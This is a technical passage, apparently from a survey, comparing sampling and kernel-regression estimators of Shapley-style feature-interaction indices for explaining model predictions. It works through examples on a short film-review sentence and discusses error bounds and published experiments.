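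For such a network, the STI at k = 2 also takes few model evaluations. Without effects among three or more features, each pair's score is its Möbius coefficient, so evaluating 211 coalitions gives every score for 20 features. However, the network cannot learn a three-way effect such as the one among "not", "very" and "good", so its predictions may be less accurate.

### Gradients and learned explanations

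Gradient-based methods use derivatives instead of removing features. The second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs measures how a small change in one alters the effect of a small change in the other. Integrated Hessians, which extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of features, averages these derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The computation grows with the number of features and steps along the path, but not exponentially.

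Integrated Hessians does not estimate the STI. Both methods follow a path from an empty input to the full one, but the STI changes the probability that each feature is present, whereas Integrated Hessians changes the feature's numerical value, so taking more steps along the path would not make their scores agree. Gradient methods also need access to the network's internals, which is rarely available for commercial language models. Networks built from ReLU units, which are linear on either side of zero, have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Hessians needs a smoothed version of them to give useful results.

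Amortised explanation moves the repeated model evaluations to an earlier stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a method that first estimates Shapley values for a set of training texts by sampling. The method then trains a BERT-based model to predict those values from the text alone, by minimising the squared error. Explaining a new text takes one run of the BERT-based model and no runs of the original classifier on altered inputs.

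If sampling takes as much computation for each new text as for each training text, the method saves computation only when there are more new texts than training texts, and training the second model raises that threshold. Random errors in the training scores partly average out, but the second model learns any systematic error. It may also do badly on texts unlike its training texts, and extra evaluations cannot improve its answer as they would improve a sampled estimate. The method predicts one score per word. An STI version for 20-word sentences would need to predict 190 pair scores for each sentence, and its training set would need reliable estimates of all of them.

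## How do sampling estimators work?

Sampling estimators run the network on randomly chosen coalitions and take a weighted average of the outputs. The simplest one replaces the STI's average over all orderings of the features with an average over a few random orderings, as Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest.

### Permutation sampling

For k = 2, the procedure has four steps:

1. Evaluate v(∅) and v for each single feature. This gives the single-feature scores exactly.
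2. Draw a random ordering of the features.
3. For each pair, take the set T of features that come before both members and compute the pair's discrete derivative at T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then average the derivatives for each pair.

An estimator for network A might first sample the ordering "good", "very", "not". Nothing comes before "good", so its pairs with "not" and "very" get their derivatives at the empty coalition, −1.2 and 0.2. "Not" and "very" both come after "good", so their pair gets its derivative with "good" present, −0.3. If the second ordering is "very", "good", "not", the same three pairs get −1.5, 0.2 and 0.0. Averaging the two orderings gives estimates of −1.35, 0.2 and −0.15, while the exact scores are −1.3, 0.1 and −0.1.

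In both orderings the three values add up to −1.3, the correct total, so the estimates also add up to exactly that total after any number of orderings. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) makes the same point about Shapley values, as long as each ordering is used for all the features.

To count the evaluations, note that an ordering has n + 1 initial segments, from the empty set to the full one. The pairs also need coalitions that consist of an initial segment plus one later feature, and n(n − 1)/2 of these are not initial segments themselves. Together that makes

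n(n + 1)/2 + 1

evaluations for one ordering, or 121 for 15 features, and they update all 105 pairs. Every later ordering needs at most 104 new ones, because the empty, single-feature and full coalitions are already in the cache.

These counts assume caching, which *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also recommends for Shapley values. But in *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) count four evaluations for every pair in their version of permutation sampling, or 420 per ordering. A budget of 2,000 evaluations then covers 4 orderings instead of 19, so comparing published error curves requires knowing which count each one uses.

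An ordering gives less information for the Shapley interaction index (SII). The SII treats a pair as one fused player, so an ordering updates only the pairs whose members are next to each other. With evaluations reused within the ordering, this takes 2n evaluations. For 15 features, that means 30 evaluations to update 14 of the 105 pairs. A given pair is adjacent in 2/15 of all orderings, so updating it once takes 7.5 orderings on average, or 225 evaluations without caching between orderings.

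Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) wrote in *SVARM-IQ* that they knew of no theoretical analysis of permutation sampling for interaction indices, but the basic error formula for the STI is simple. Each ordering gives an independent, unbiased value for every pair, so after M orderings the MSE of a pair's score is the variance of its derivative divided by M. For "not" and "good" in the film sentence, this is 0.02/M.

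### Using every output for every score

Permutation sampling uses each model output to estimate interactions only for the pairs whose derivatives contain it. SHAP-IQ, an estimator by Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, uses every output in the estimates for all pairs. Thies and colleagues call this idea maximum sample reuse.

It rests on a rearrangement of the formula for the index. An interaction score is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives Δ_S v(T), and each derivative is a sum of outputs v(T ∪ L) with alternating signs, where L is a subset of S. Now take any coalition U. It splits in exactly one way into a part inside S, which must be L, and a part outside S, which must be T. So v(U) appears exactly once in the whole formula, and

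score(S) = Σ v(U) · (−1)^(s − l) · w(u − l),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ coalitions U, u is the size of U, l is the size of its overlap with S, and w(t) is the weight that the index gives to a context of size t. For the STI of a group of size k, w(t) = (k/n)/C(n − 1, t).

The outputs in this sum are the same for every S, and only the weights change. In the film sentence, the output for "good" alone has weight −2/3 in the score of "not" and "good", −2/3 in the score of "very" and "good", and +1/3 in the score of "not" and "very", so one run of the network contributes to all three scores. This rearrangement works for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy, once its weights are known.

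To estimate the sum, SHAP-IQ draws coalitions with known probabilities p(U) and averages the terms

v(U) · (weight of U) / p(U).

Dividing by p(U) compensates for drawing some coalitions more often than others. The expected value of a term is the sum over all U of p(U) times the term. The p(U) factors cancel, leaving the exact score, so the estimator is unbiased.

An important refinement is to subtract v(∅) from every output before estimating the score. This doesn't change the exact score, because the weights for a given S add up to zero over all coalitions. The weights in a random sample usually don't add up to zero, so any constant part of the output adds noise to the estimate. Fumagalli and colleagues subtract v(∅) first because they warn that the variance would otherwise grow with v(∅)².

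### Very small and very large coalitions

Few coalitions are very small or very large, and their weights are large. SHAP-IQ therefore evaluates all coalitions of a given size when random sampling would draw each of them at least once on average.

Suppose there are 15 features and a budget of 2,000. The empty and full coalitions take two evaluations. If the estimator used the other 1,998 to draw a size from 1 to 14 at random and then a coalition of that size, each single feature would come up 9.5 times on average. It is better to evaluate all coalitions of sizes 1 and 14 once. After that, each pair would come up 1.6 times, so sizes 2 and 13 qualify as well. Each triple would come up only 0.4 times, so sampling starts there. The exact part takes 242 evaluations and leaves 1,758 for random coalitions of 3 to 12 features. (By default, Fumagalli and colleagues favour small and large sizes more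 strongly, which leads to the same cut-off here.)

For the STI, the exact part must also include every coalition with fewer than k members, because the lower-order scores depend on them.

### An estimate by hand

Three words form only eight coalitions, so one would normally evaluate them all. To illustrate sampling, suppose instead that we evaluate every coalition of size 0, 1 and 3, and have two evaluations left for the three two-word coalitions, each of which has probability 1/3.

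After subtracting v(∅) = 0.1, the outputs are −0.1 for "not", 0.7 for "good", 0.0 for "very" and −0.7 for the full sentence. The exact part of the score for "not" and "good" is then

(−2/3)(−0.1) + (−2/3)(0.7) + (1/3)(0.0) + (1/3)(−0.7) = −0.63.

If we draw the coalition {"not", "good"}, its output is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 and its weight is 2/3. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1/3, the probability of drawing this coalition, gives a term of −1.2. The table lists the terms for all pairs and all possible draws, and the estimates if the two draws are {"not", "good"} and {"very", "good"}.

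| Pair | Exact part | Term if "not", "good" | Term if "very", "good" | Term if "not", "very" | Estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | −0.63 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.68 | −1.3 |
| "very", "good" | −0.73 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| "not", "very" | 0.07 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.1 |
| Sum | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The first estimate is −0.63 + (−1.2 − 0.9)/2 = −1.68, which is rather far off. Over all possible pairs of draws, the MSE averaged over the three scores is 0.20. A single ordering in permutation sampling also takes seven evaluations here, and its MSE is 0.02. Permutation sampling does better because it subtracts outputs from the same context, so whatever they have in common cancels. But a sentence this short favors permutation sampling, since a single ordering of 15 words takes 121 evaluations.

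### Why the estimates still add up

The terms in each column of the table sum to zero, so a random draw moves credit between pairs without changing the total, which the exact part has already fixed.

The same holds for longer inputs. With 15 features, a sampled coalition of five contains both members of 10 pairs, one member of 50 pairs, and neither member of 45. The STI weights for these three kinds of pair are in the ratio 5.5 to −2 to 1, so they sum to zero over all pairs: 10 × 5.5 − 50 × 2 + 45 × 1 = 0. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the weights cancel for groups of any size k, whenever the sampled coalition has between k and n − k members. Since the scores below the top order are exact, the complete set of STI estimates satisfies efficiency.

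In a numerical check in the same paper, the top-order scores of the SII also cancel, but those of Faith-Shap do not. Scores that add up correctly are convenient for the reader of an explanation, but this is little evidence that they are accurate, as the estimate of −1.68 shows.

### What the Chebyshev bound promises

Let σ² be the variance of a single term for a given score, and K the number of random draws. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

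P(error > ε) ≤ σ² / (K ε²).

Setting K = σ²/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000σ² is enough to keep the error of one score below 0.1 with 95% probability. The value of σ² is not known in advance, but it can be estimated from the variance of the sampled terms, and SHAP-IQ updates this estimate as it samples.

The bound covers one score at a time. If all 105 pairs have the same σ², the simplest way to extend the guarantee to all of them together is to add up their failure probabilities, which multiplies the number of draws in the bound by 105. Chebyshev's inequality assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the terms, so the number of draws actually needed is usually much lower.

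### Averaging within strata

Some of SHAP-IQ's error is unrelated to interactions. If the sample happens to contain too many coalitions with "good", scores shift even if the network treats all such coalitions alike. SVARM-IQ removes this error by sorting the coalitions into groups, or strata, and averaging within each one.

For a given pair S, a stratum consists of all coalitions that have the same overlap with S and the same number of other features. The possible overlaps are neither member, only the first, only the second, or both. With 15 features, the number of others runs from 0 to 13, so each pair has 4 × 14 = 56 strata. The STI of the pair is

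Σ a(q) · [A(both, q) − A(first, q) − A(second, q) + A(neither, q)],

where the sum runs over the number q of other features, A is the average output in a stratum, and a(q) = 2(n − 1 − q)/[n(n − 1)] is the total STI weight of all contexts of size q.

The estimator draws a coalition size, then a random coalition of that size, and runs the network on it. For every pair, that coalition belongs to exactly one stratum, so the output updates one average per pair. At the end, the formula turns the averages into scores. Changing a(q) gives another index from the same averages, without running the network again. SVARM-IQ also evaluates every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes, as SHAP-IQ does.

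The gain is clearest for a majority vote. Its output depends only on how many features are present, so all coalitions in a stratum have the same output. One sample from each stratum makes every score exact, whereas SHAP-IQ would still have random error. For a real network, outputs within a stratum vary, but probably less than outputs across all coalitions.

For pairs under the SII, Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that

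MSE ≤ (2/B) · Σ σ²(stratum),

where the sum runs over the strata of the pair that need sampling, and B is the number of evaluations left for random draws. Their general theorem also covers the STI. Inserting a(q) multiplies each variance in the sum by [2(n − 1 − q)/n]². With 15 features, this factor is about 3.5 when no other feature is present and 0.02 when all 13 are. Noise in nearly empty inputs therefore matters most, as one would expect from an index that favours small contexts. Dividing the bound by ε² gives a Chebyshev guarantee like the one for SHAP-IQ.

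The proof requires at least one sample in every stratum. Kolpaczki and colleagues ensure this with a warm-up phase, which they add only for the theoretical analysis. With 15 features, the warm-up takes up to 48 evaluations for each of the 105 pairs, or 5,040 in total, so the guarantee does not cover a budget of 2,000. Without the warm-up, a stratum with no samples keeps its starting value of zero, which can bias the score.

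Memory is another limit. The number of averages for 15 features is 5,880 for pairs and 47,320 for triples.

### How the error grows with group size

With independent draws, the mean squared error (MSE) of an unbiased estimator falls as 1/m, where m is the number of model evaluations. Halving the typical error, which is the square root of the MSE, therefore takes four times as many evaluations. This applies to both permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ, and whether an estimator is useful at a realistic m depends on the constant in front of 1/m.

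Thies and colleagues calculated this constant for maximum sample reuse in 2026. If all m coalitions are random draws with probabilities p(U), then

variance = (1/m) · [Σ v(U)² · w(u − l)² / p(U) − score(S)²],

with the sum over all coalitions U. This follows from the definition of variance: the first part is the average squared term, and the second is the square of the average term. If no output exceeds 1 in magnitude, the variance is at most Γ/m, where Γ = Σ w(u − l)²/p(U) depends only on the index, the sampling probabilities, n and s.

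They then let the estimator choose each coalition size from 0 to n with equal probability. For the SII, Γ grows as log n for single features and as n^(s−1) for groups of s ≥ 2 features. They also show that the variance can grow this fast, using a function with v = 1 for every coalition. All its interactions are zero, but the estimates have variance Γ/m. Subtracting v(∅) removes the variance in this case, but not for a function that is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for all others. For the Banzhaf interaction index, Γ grows only as √n for any fixed s.

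The n^(s−1) result is for the SII, but the identity holds for any weights, so we can insert those of the STI. For a pair, the coalitions that contain both members and q other features contribute

[4(n + 1) / (n(n − 1))] · (n − 1 − q)² / [(q + 1)(q + 2)]

to Γ. When n is large and q is small, this is about 4n/[(q + 1)(q + 2)]. The fractions 1/[(q + 1)(q + 2)] add up to 1 over all q, so these coalitions contribute about 4n in total. Coalitions with one member of the pair add only about 8 log n, and those with neither add about 4. For groups of size k ≥ 2, the same calculation gives

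Γ ≈ k² · n^(k−1) / [(k − 1) · (k − 1)!].

The STI therefore has the same growth as the SII, n^(k−1), but for large n its constant is k²/2 times as large, which is 2 times for pairs and 4.5 times for triples.

With 15 features, the exact values of Γ for the STI are 7 at k = 1, 71 at k = 2 and 729 at k = 3. Guaranteeing an MSE of 0.01 would take about 700, 7,100 and 73,000 evaluations respectively. The last figure is more than twice the 32,768 possible coalitions, so this worst-case guarantee is useless for triples.

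Much of the constant comes from rare coalitions with large weights. The coalition containing only the pair comes up once in 1,680 draws, and the estimator then multiplies its output by 224. This coalition accounts for 30 of the 71. Evaluating the small and large coalition sizes exactly therefore reduces the constant considerably. In the example with 242 exact evaluations, Γ for the remaining sizes is about 17.

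One could also choose the sampling probabilities in proportion to a single pair's weights. Thies and colleagues show that the variance is then at most 4^s/m, or 16/m for a pair, regardless of the number of features. But because those probabilities suit only that pair, estimating 105 pairs would mean splitting the budget among them, which raises the bound to 1,680/m for each. It is therefore better to share the samples across pairs and accept the larger constant.

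The identity also contains the squared outputs v(U)² rather than the joint effects. For a network that adds up the effects of its words, permutation sampling gives every pair a score of exactly zero after one ordering, while SHAP-IQ returns random noise around zero. When the joint effects vary greatly between contexts, however, permutation sampling can be far less accurate than SHAP-IQ. With outputs between −1 and 1, a pair's derivative can have a variance of up to 16. At 104 evaluations per ordering, the resulting MSE can reach about 1,660/m, compared with at most 71/m for SHAP-IQ. Subtracting a good approximation of v before sampling would shrink the squared outputs, which is the idea behind residual correction in surrogate methods.

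## How do kernel estimators work?

A kernel estimator runs the network on sampled coalitions, fits a simple formula to the outputs and takes the scores from the fitted coefficients. The kernel is the set of weights the fit gives to coalitions of different sizes. With the right weights, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the desired scores.

### KernelSHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017. It uses the least-squares property of Shapley values on which Faith-Shap also builds, and which Charnes and colleagues had proved in 1988: the Shapley values φ(i) minimise

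Σ w(t) · [v(T) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i)]², with w(t) = 1 / [C(n, t) · t · (n − t)],

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions T of 1 to n − 1 features and the inner sum over the features in T. The efficiency axiom acts as a constraint on the fit. Other weights give other indices, as Covert and Lee's *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out.

With three features, w(t) is 1/6 for all six coalitions. The Shapley values in the film sentence are −0.8 for "not", 0.0 for "very" and 0.1 for "good", and they leave these residuals:

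| Words present | v(T) − v(∅) | Sum of Shapley values | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| "very" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "good" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "not", "very" | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| "not", "good" | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| "very", "good" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The fit is poor because scores for single words cannot represent negation, but no other single-word scores fit better. For each of the words "not", "very" and "good", the residuals of the coalitions that contain it add up to 1.5, so moving a little credit from one word to another does not improve the fit.

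KernelSHAP solves the same problem on a sample:

1. Evaluate v(∅) and v(N).
2. Draw coalitions of 1 to n − 1 features, with probabilities proportional to w(t), and evaluate v on each.
3. Find the scores that minimise the sum of squared residuals over the sample, subject to the constraint. The draws already follow the weights, so each one counts equally.

Most implementations also use paired sampling, evaluating each drawn coalition T together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Suppose we draw "good" and "not", each with its complement. "Good" adds 0.7 to the empty sentence and −0.6 to the other two words, so its estimate is the average, 0.05. The same calculation gives −0.85 for "not", and the constraint leaves 0.1 for "very". All three are within 0.1 of the exact values. If we evaluated only the two single words, the fit would give 0.7 for "good", −0.1 for "not"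 and −1.3 for "very".

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a regression that also has a term for every pair of features. *OddSHAP* (Fumagalli and colleagues) explains that this is because Shapley values depend only on the differences v(T) − v(complement of T). Pairing separates these differences from the sums v(T) + v(complement of T), so the sums no longer affect the Shapley estimates.

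### The unbiased variant

Without the constraint, the least-squares solution satisfies Aφ = b, where A(i, j) is the probability that a random coalition T contains both i and j, and b(i) is the average of v(T) − v(∅) over all draws, counted as zero when T lacks i. KernelSHAP estimates A and b from the same sample, which makes its errors hard to analyse. But A does not depend on the network, so it can be calculated exactly, leaving only b to estimate. Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP does this, and Fumagalli and colleagues show that their method is closely linked to SHAP-IQ for single features.

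Covert and Lee found that the unbiased variant performs worse than KernelSHAP, even though it uses the exact A. The film sentence illustrates this. It has three complementary pairs of coalitions, so there are three ways to sample two pairs. Averaged over these three samples, the mean squared error is 0.005 for KernelSHAP and 0.043 for the unbiased variant.

The reason is clearest for a network that adds up the effects of its words. KernelSHAP then finds the exact scores as soon as the sample determines them, because the right formula fits every output perfectly. The unbiased variant still has random error, because an uneven sample changes b but not A.

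### Sampling by leverage

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Leverage scores, which measure how much a regression depends on each row of its data, are a more principled choice. The leverage score of a row x in a matrix X is x(XᵀX)⁺xᵀ, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. A matrix with a row for every coalition is far too large to process, but Musco and Witter (2024) prove in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that the score of a coalition of size t is proportional to 1/C(n, t). We can therefore sample by leverage by drawing a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then drawing a random coalition of that size.

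With 15 features, this method, called Leverage SHAP, draws a coalition of size 1 or 14 about 14% of the time, compared with 33% for KernelSHAP. It corrects for the difference by multiplying each squared residual by w(t) divided by the sampling probability.

Call the minimum of the full weighted sum of squares the misfit. Musco and Witter prove that

m = O(n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ))

evaluations are enough to find scores whose weighted sum of squares is at most (1 + ε) times the misfit, with probability 1 − δ. When they first submitted the paper, no comparable guarantee existed for KernelSHAP, though they note that Chen and colleagues later proved one.

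This bounds how well the scores predict v, but a reader of an explanation wants to know how accurate the scores are. For Shapley values with the weights w(t), the misfit of estimated scores that satisfy the efficiency constraint exceeds the minimum misfit by exactly their mean squared error (MSE). In the film sentence, the minimum is 0.3317, and the estimates from the two pairs of coalitions give 0.3367. The difference is 0.005, as before. The MSE is therefore guaranteed to be at most ε times the minimum misfit. For a fixed δ, this bound eventually falls as 1/m and is proportional to the number of features and to the minimum misfit.

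### One column for every group

Tsai and colleagues estimate Faith-Shap by running the same regression with a constant term and one column for every group of up to k features. A group's column contains 1 for coalitions that include the whole group and 0 for all others. The regression is constrained to fit the empty and full coalitions exactly.

In the film sentence at k = 2, the fit assigns −0.05 to "not", 0.05 to "very" and 0.75 to "good". For the pairs, it assigns −1.35 to "not" and "good", 0.05 to "very" and "good", and −0.15 to "not" and "very". Every prediction is now within 0.05 of the true output, and the misfit falls from 0.33 to 0.0025.

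The price is the number of columns:

| Features | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 121 | 576 |
| 60 | 61 | 1,831 | 36,051 |

With 15 features and k = 2, the two constraints leave 119 coefficients to estimate. If the sample contains fewer than 119 different coalitions besides the empty and full ones, infinitely many sets of scores fit it equally well. Estimating the score of only one pair doesn't reduce the number of evaluations needed, because the regression estimates all the scores together.

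### KernelSHAP-IQ and the Shapley interaction index

Fumagalli and colleagues developed KernelSHAP-IQ to estimate the Shapley interaction index (SII), which the Faith-Shap regression does not give. KernelSHAP-IQ fits one order at a time. It relies on the fact that, at k = 2, the prediction of the k-Shapley values for a coalition T is the sum of the Shapley values of T's members, minus half the SII of every pair with exactly one member in T.

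The estimator therefore first runs KernelSHAP and subtracts the fitted predictions from the model's outputs. It then fits the residuals with one column per pair, containing −1/2 if the coalition splits the pair and 0 if not. In this regression, a coalition of t features has weight 1/C(n − 4, t − 2) if t is between 2 and n − 2, and a very large weight otherwise.

In the table above, "good" alone leaves a residual of 0.6, and its complement leaves 0.7. Both split the same two pairs, "not" and "good", and "very" and "good", so the fit can only match the average, 0.65. The SIIs of these two pairs must therefore add up to −1.3. In the same way, the SIIs of the two pairs that contain "not" must add up to −1.5, and those of the two that contain "very" to −0.1. Solving the three equations gives the exact SIIs, which are −1.35 for "not" and "good", 0.05 for "very" and "good", and −0.15 for "not" and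 "very".

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the method gives the exact pair scores for any v with at least four features, once the sample includes every coalition and the large weight tends to infinity. For triples and larger groups, they only conjecture that the method is exact, though they checked this numerically for n ≥ 2k. The conjectured method also has to treat coalitions with fewer than k or more than n − k features separately, multiplying their residuals directly by the SII weights.

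When the orders are fitted in stages, errors in the Shapley values enter the residuals and affect the estimates for pairs, and errors in the pairs then affect the triples. The paper also describes an "inconsistent" variant that fits all orders in a single regression with KernelSHAP's weights. This variant often does well with few evaluations, but its interaction scores do not converge to the SII.

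### The polynomial route to the STI

No other set of weights in the Faith-Shap regression yields the Shapley-Taylor index (STI), as long as the weights are finite for all coalitions except the empty and full ones. This follows from the uniqueness proof for Faith-Shap, because the STI satisfies the same four axioms.

Thies and colleagues propose fitting a polynomial and converting it to the desired interaction index. The polynomial is a regression on the features' presence or absence, with one column per group of features. Its regression coefficients are its Möbius coefficients, so it can be converted to any index that has a Möbius form. For the STI, this means dividing the coefficient of each group of t > k features equally among its C(t, k) subgroups of size k. They published error measurements for the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, but not for the STI.

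The conversion is exact for the polynomial but not necessarily for the network. If the polynomial stops at order k, it has no terms for larger groups to share out, so the "STI" scores are the regression coefficients. With KernelSHAP's weights, these coefficients are the Faith-Shap scores. As evaluations increase, the estimate for "not" and "good" would converge to −1.35 instead of −1.3.

At k = 2, every Möbius coefficient m(R) of a group of r > 2 features biases the score of each pair inside R by

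4(r − 2) / [r(r² − 1)] · m(R).

The regression gives the pair 1.5 times its correct share of a three-way effect, twice its share of a five-way effect, and almost 3 times its share of an effect involving a very large group.

A higher-order polynomial reduces the bias. In the four-way cross, which is 1 only when all four features are present, each pair's STI at k = 2 is 1/6, or 0.167. A second-order fit gives 0.300, a third-order fit gives 0.133, and a fourth-order fit is exact. But with 15 features, a fourth-order polynomial has 1,941 terms.

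Shapley values do not have this problem. *PolySHAP* proves that the best polynomial fit to v has the same Shapley values as v, whichever groups the polynomial includes. The Shapley values are the best linear fit to v under KernelSHAP's weights, and fitting a larger polynomial first, under the same weights, does not change that linear fit. This guarantee does not extend to the STI, because KernelSHAP's weights are the wrong ones for it.

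### A regression whose solution is the STI

No published kernel estimator seems to target the STI directly, but it is possible to construct one. The impossibility result assumes finite weights for all coalitions between the empty and the full one. The STI scores below order k are Möbius coefficients, which reproduce v exactly on coalitions with fewer than k features. This suggests requiring an exact fit on those coalitions, which amounts to giving them infinite weight.

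Let u(T) be v(T) minus the Möbius coefficients of all subsets of T with fewer than k members, including the empty set. Then find the scores b(S) of the groups of size k that minimise

Σ [1 / C(n − k − 1, t − k)] · [u(T) − Σ b(S)]²,

where the outer sum runs over coalitions of k to n − 1 features and the inner sum over the groups of size k inside T. The scores b(S) must add up to u(N). The solution is the STI. At k = 1, the weights are proportional to w(t), and the regression is KernelSHAP's.

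For the film sentence at k = 2, only the three two-word coalitions are left to fit. Their values of u are −1.2 for "not" and "good", 0.2 for "very" and "good", and 0.0 for "not" and "very". These add up to −1.0, but u(N) is −1.3, so the best fit lowers each by 0.1. This gives −1.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the exact STI scores.

By linearity, it is enough to prove the general case for the unanimity game of a set R with r members. If r ≤ k, the STI scores fit every output exactly. If r > k, they predict C(j, k)/C(r, k) for a coalition with j members of R. That is correct when j = r or j < k, and too high otherwise. As with KernelSHAP, the fit is optimal if the weighted residuals of the coalitions containing S, leaving out N itself, have the same total for every group S of size k. Writing the weights as integrals shows that this total is

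−(n − k) · [1/(k + 1) + … + 1/r],

however many members S shares with R.

For example, with five features, k = 2 and R = {1, 2, 3}, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1 for coalitions of two, three and four features. The residual is −1/3 for coalitions with exactly two members of R and 0 for all others. Four coalitions with a nonzero residual contain the pair {1, 2}. Their weights add up to 3, so their weighted residuals add up to −1. Four such coalitions contain {1, 4} and three contain {4, 5}. The weights again add up to 3 for each pair, so the total is also −1.

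The argument from *PolySHAP* now works for the STI too. One can add columns for groups larger than k, fit under these weights and constraints, and convert the result, without introducing a bias that persists at full budget. These are the estimates for a pair in the four-way cross, when the fit uses every coalition:

| Order of polynomial | KernelSHAP weights | STI weights | Exact STI |
|---|---|---|---|
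| 2 | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

With 15 features and k = 2, an estimator would use 17 evaluations on the empty, single-feature and full coalitions, then fit 105 pair scores to a sample of the remaining coalitions. Two-feature coalitions carry about 42% of the total weight, so it would make sense to evaluate all 105 of them. The estimator should behave much like KernelSHAP, but nobody seems to have benchmarked it.

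It also has the likely weakness that its single-feature scores cannot adjust to improve the fit, so its misfit can be much larger than Faith-Shap's. This happens in the 11-person team example with p = 0.2, where every STI score is zero.

### What determines the error

The error of SHAP-IQ depends on the size of the outputs, while the error of a regression depends on how far the outputs are from the best-fitting formula. If v contains only single and pair effects, a Faith-Shap regression at k = 2 recovers every score exactly from any sample that determines the 119 free coefficients, no matter how large the effects are. If the network has strong effects of three or more features, the residuals are larger and the scores depend more on which coalitions are sampled.

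Adding columns reduces the misfit but requires more samples. *PolySHAP* extends the leverage guarantee to polynomials, with the number of columns in place of n. For 15 features, going from single features to pairs raises that number from 15 to 120, not counting the constant, so the same ε takes roughly eight times as many evaluations. For Shapley values, this is worthwhile if the pairs reduce the misfit by more than a factor of eight. (Nobody has a simple formula for the leverage scores of these larger regressions. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend using the single-feature ones, which they found to be similar.)

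Estimating pair scores requires including the pair columns in the regression, so the budget must be large enough to fit them. When the sample is only slightly larger than the number of free coefficients, the fit follows the residuals too closely and the estimates can be far off.

Tsai and colleagues regularise the regression with an L1 penalty, which is a constant α times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty favours formulas in which most groups score exactly zero, so if only a few groups matter, the regression can find them from fewer samples than it has columns. Their tests used α = 10⁻³ for film reviews and α = 10⁻⁶ for a table of bank customers.

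The penalty also biases the scores that remain. In the simplest case, with a single coefficient whose least-squares estimate is b, minimising (β − b)²/2 + α|β| moves the estimate towards zero by α, or sets it to zero if |b| is smaller than α. With α = 0.1, a score of −1.2 becomes −1.1 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0. If α stays fixed as the number of evaluations grows, the bias remains, so a penalty that helps at 200 evaluations may be the main source of error at 20,000.

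## Do kernel estimators need fewer evaluations than sampling?

On inputs with up to about 16 features, regression usually needs fewer model evaluations than sampling to estimate Faith-Shap, and often fewer to estimate the Shapley interaction index (SII). For the Shapley-Taylor index (STI), the question was still open in 2024 because there was no kernel estimator to test. One well-known experiment doesn't settle it because it compares three different indices.

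### The Faith-Shap experiment

Tsai and colleagues measured how many evaluations it takes to estimate pair scores on two datasets. One consists of IMDB film reviews, cut to their first two sentences, which a BERT model classifies with 82% accuracy. They chose 50 reviews of 15 words, removed features by deleting the words from the text, and used the model's prediction score as v. The other describes customers of a Portuguese bank by 17 features. An XGBoost model, which is an ensemble of decision trees, predicts with 90.5% accuracy whether a marketing call to a customer will succeed.

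They estimated the STI and the SII by permutation sampling, and Faith-Shap by the regression with an L1 penalty. To get the exact scores, they evaluated all 32,768 coalitions of each review and all 131,072 of each bank customer. The error is the squared difference averaged over all pairs. It leaves out single features, whose STI scores need no sampling. The results average over 50 inputs and 20 random seeds. These are the evaluations each method needed to bring the error below 0.001:

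| Index | Estimator | Film reviews | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| STI | permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Faith-Shap | regression with L1 penalty | 887 | 894 |

Faith-Shap took about a third as many evaluations as the STI on the reviews and about an eighth as many on the bank data. These counts are approximate because Tsai and colleagues checked the error only every 200 or 300 evaluations, but the gaps between the methods are much larger than those intervals.

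Faith-Shap also had the highest precision at 10, the share of the ten strongest pairs that an estimator finds. It again did best on synthetic functions with 70 and 90 features, where each function is a sum of a few random joint effects.

The permutation algorithms reuse model outputs between pairs, so wasteful sampling does not inflate their evaluation counts. With a 15-word input, each ordering needs between 104 and 121 new evaluations, so 2,781 evaluations cover about 25 orderings.

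### What the comparison leaves open

The STI and Faith-Shap rows differ in both index and estimator, so we cannot tell from the table which one accounts for the saving. The index clearly matters, since the SII takes about 40% more evaluations than the STI on both datasets, although both rows use permutation sampling. Testing whether a kernel estimator recovers the STI faster than sampling would require a kernel estimator of the STI. Running the Faith-Shap regression for longer would not answer the question, because it converges to the Faith-Shap scores.

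The threshold of 0.001 is absolute, so it is easier to reach for an index with small scores. Suppose one pair in a 15-word review scores 0.3 and the other 104 pairs score zero. An estimator that always returns zero has an average squared error of 0.09/105, or about 0.0009, and meets the threshold without running the model. Relative MSE would avoid this problem. But Faith-Shap also led on precision at 10, which does not depend on the size of the scores, so the threshold is unlikely to fully explain its lead.

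The L1 penalty also helps the regression by pulling weak scores to zero. The sampling estimators had no comparable step, although one could shrink their small estimates too. The penalty suits the synthetic functions particularly well. With 70 features there are 2,415 pairs, but the function has only 30 joint effects of at most five features each. A five-feature effect contains ten pairs, so at most 300 pairs can have a non-zero score.

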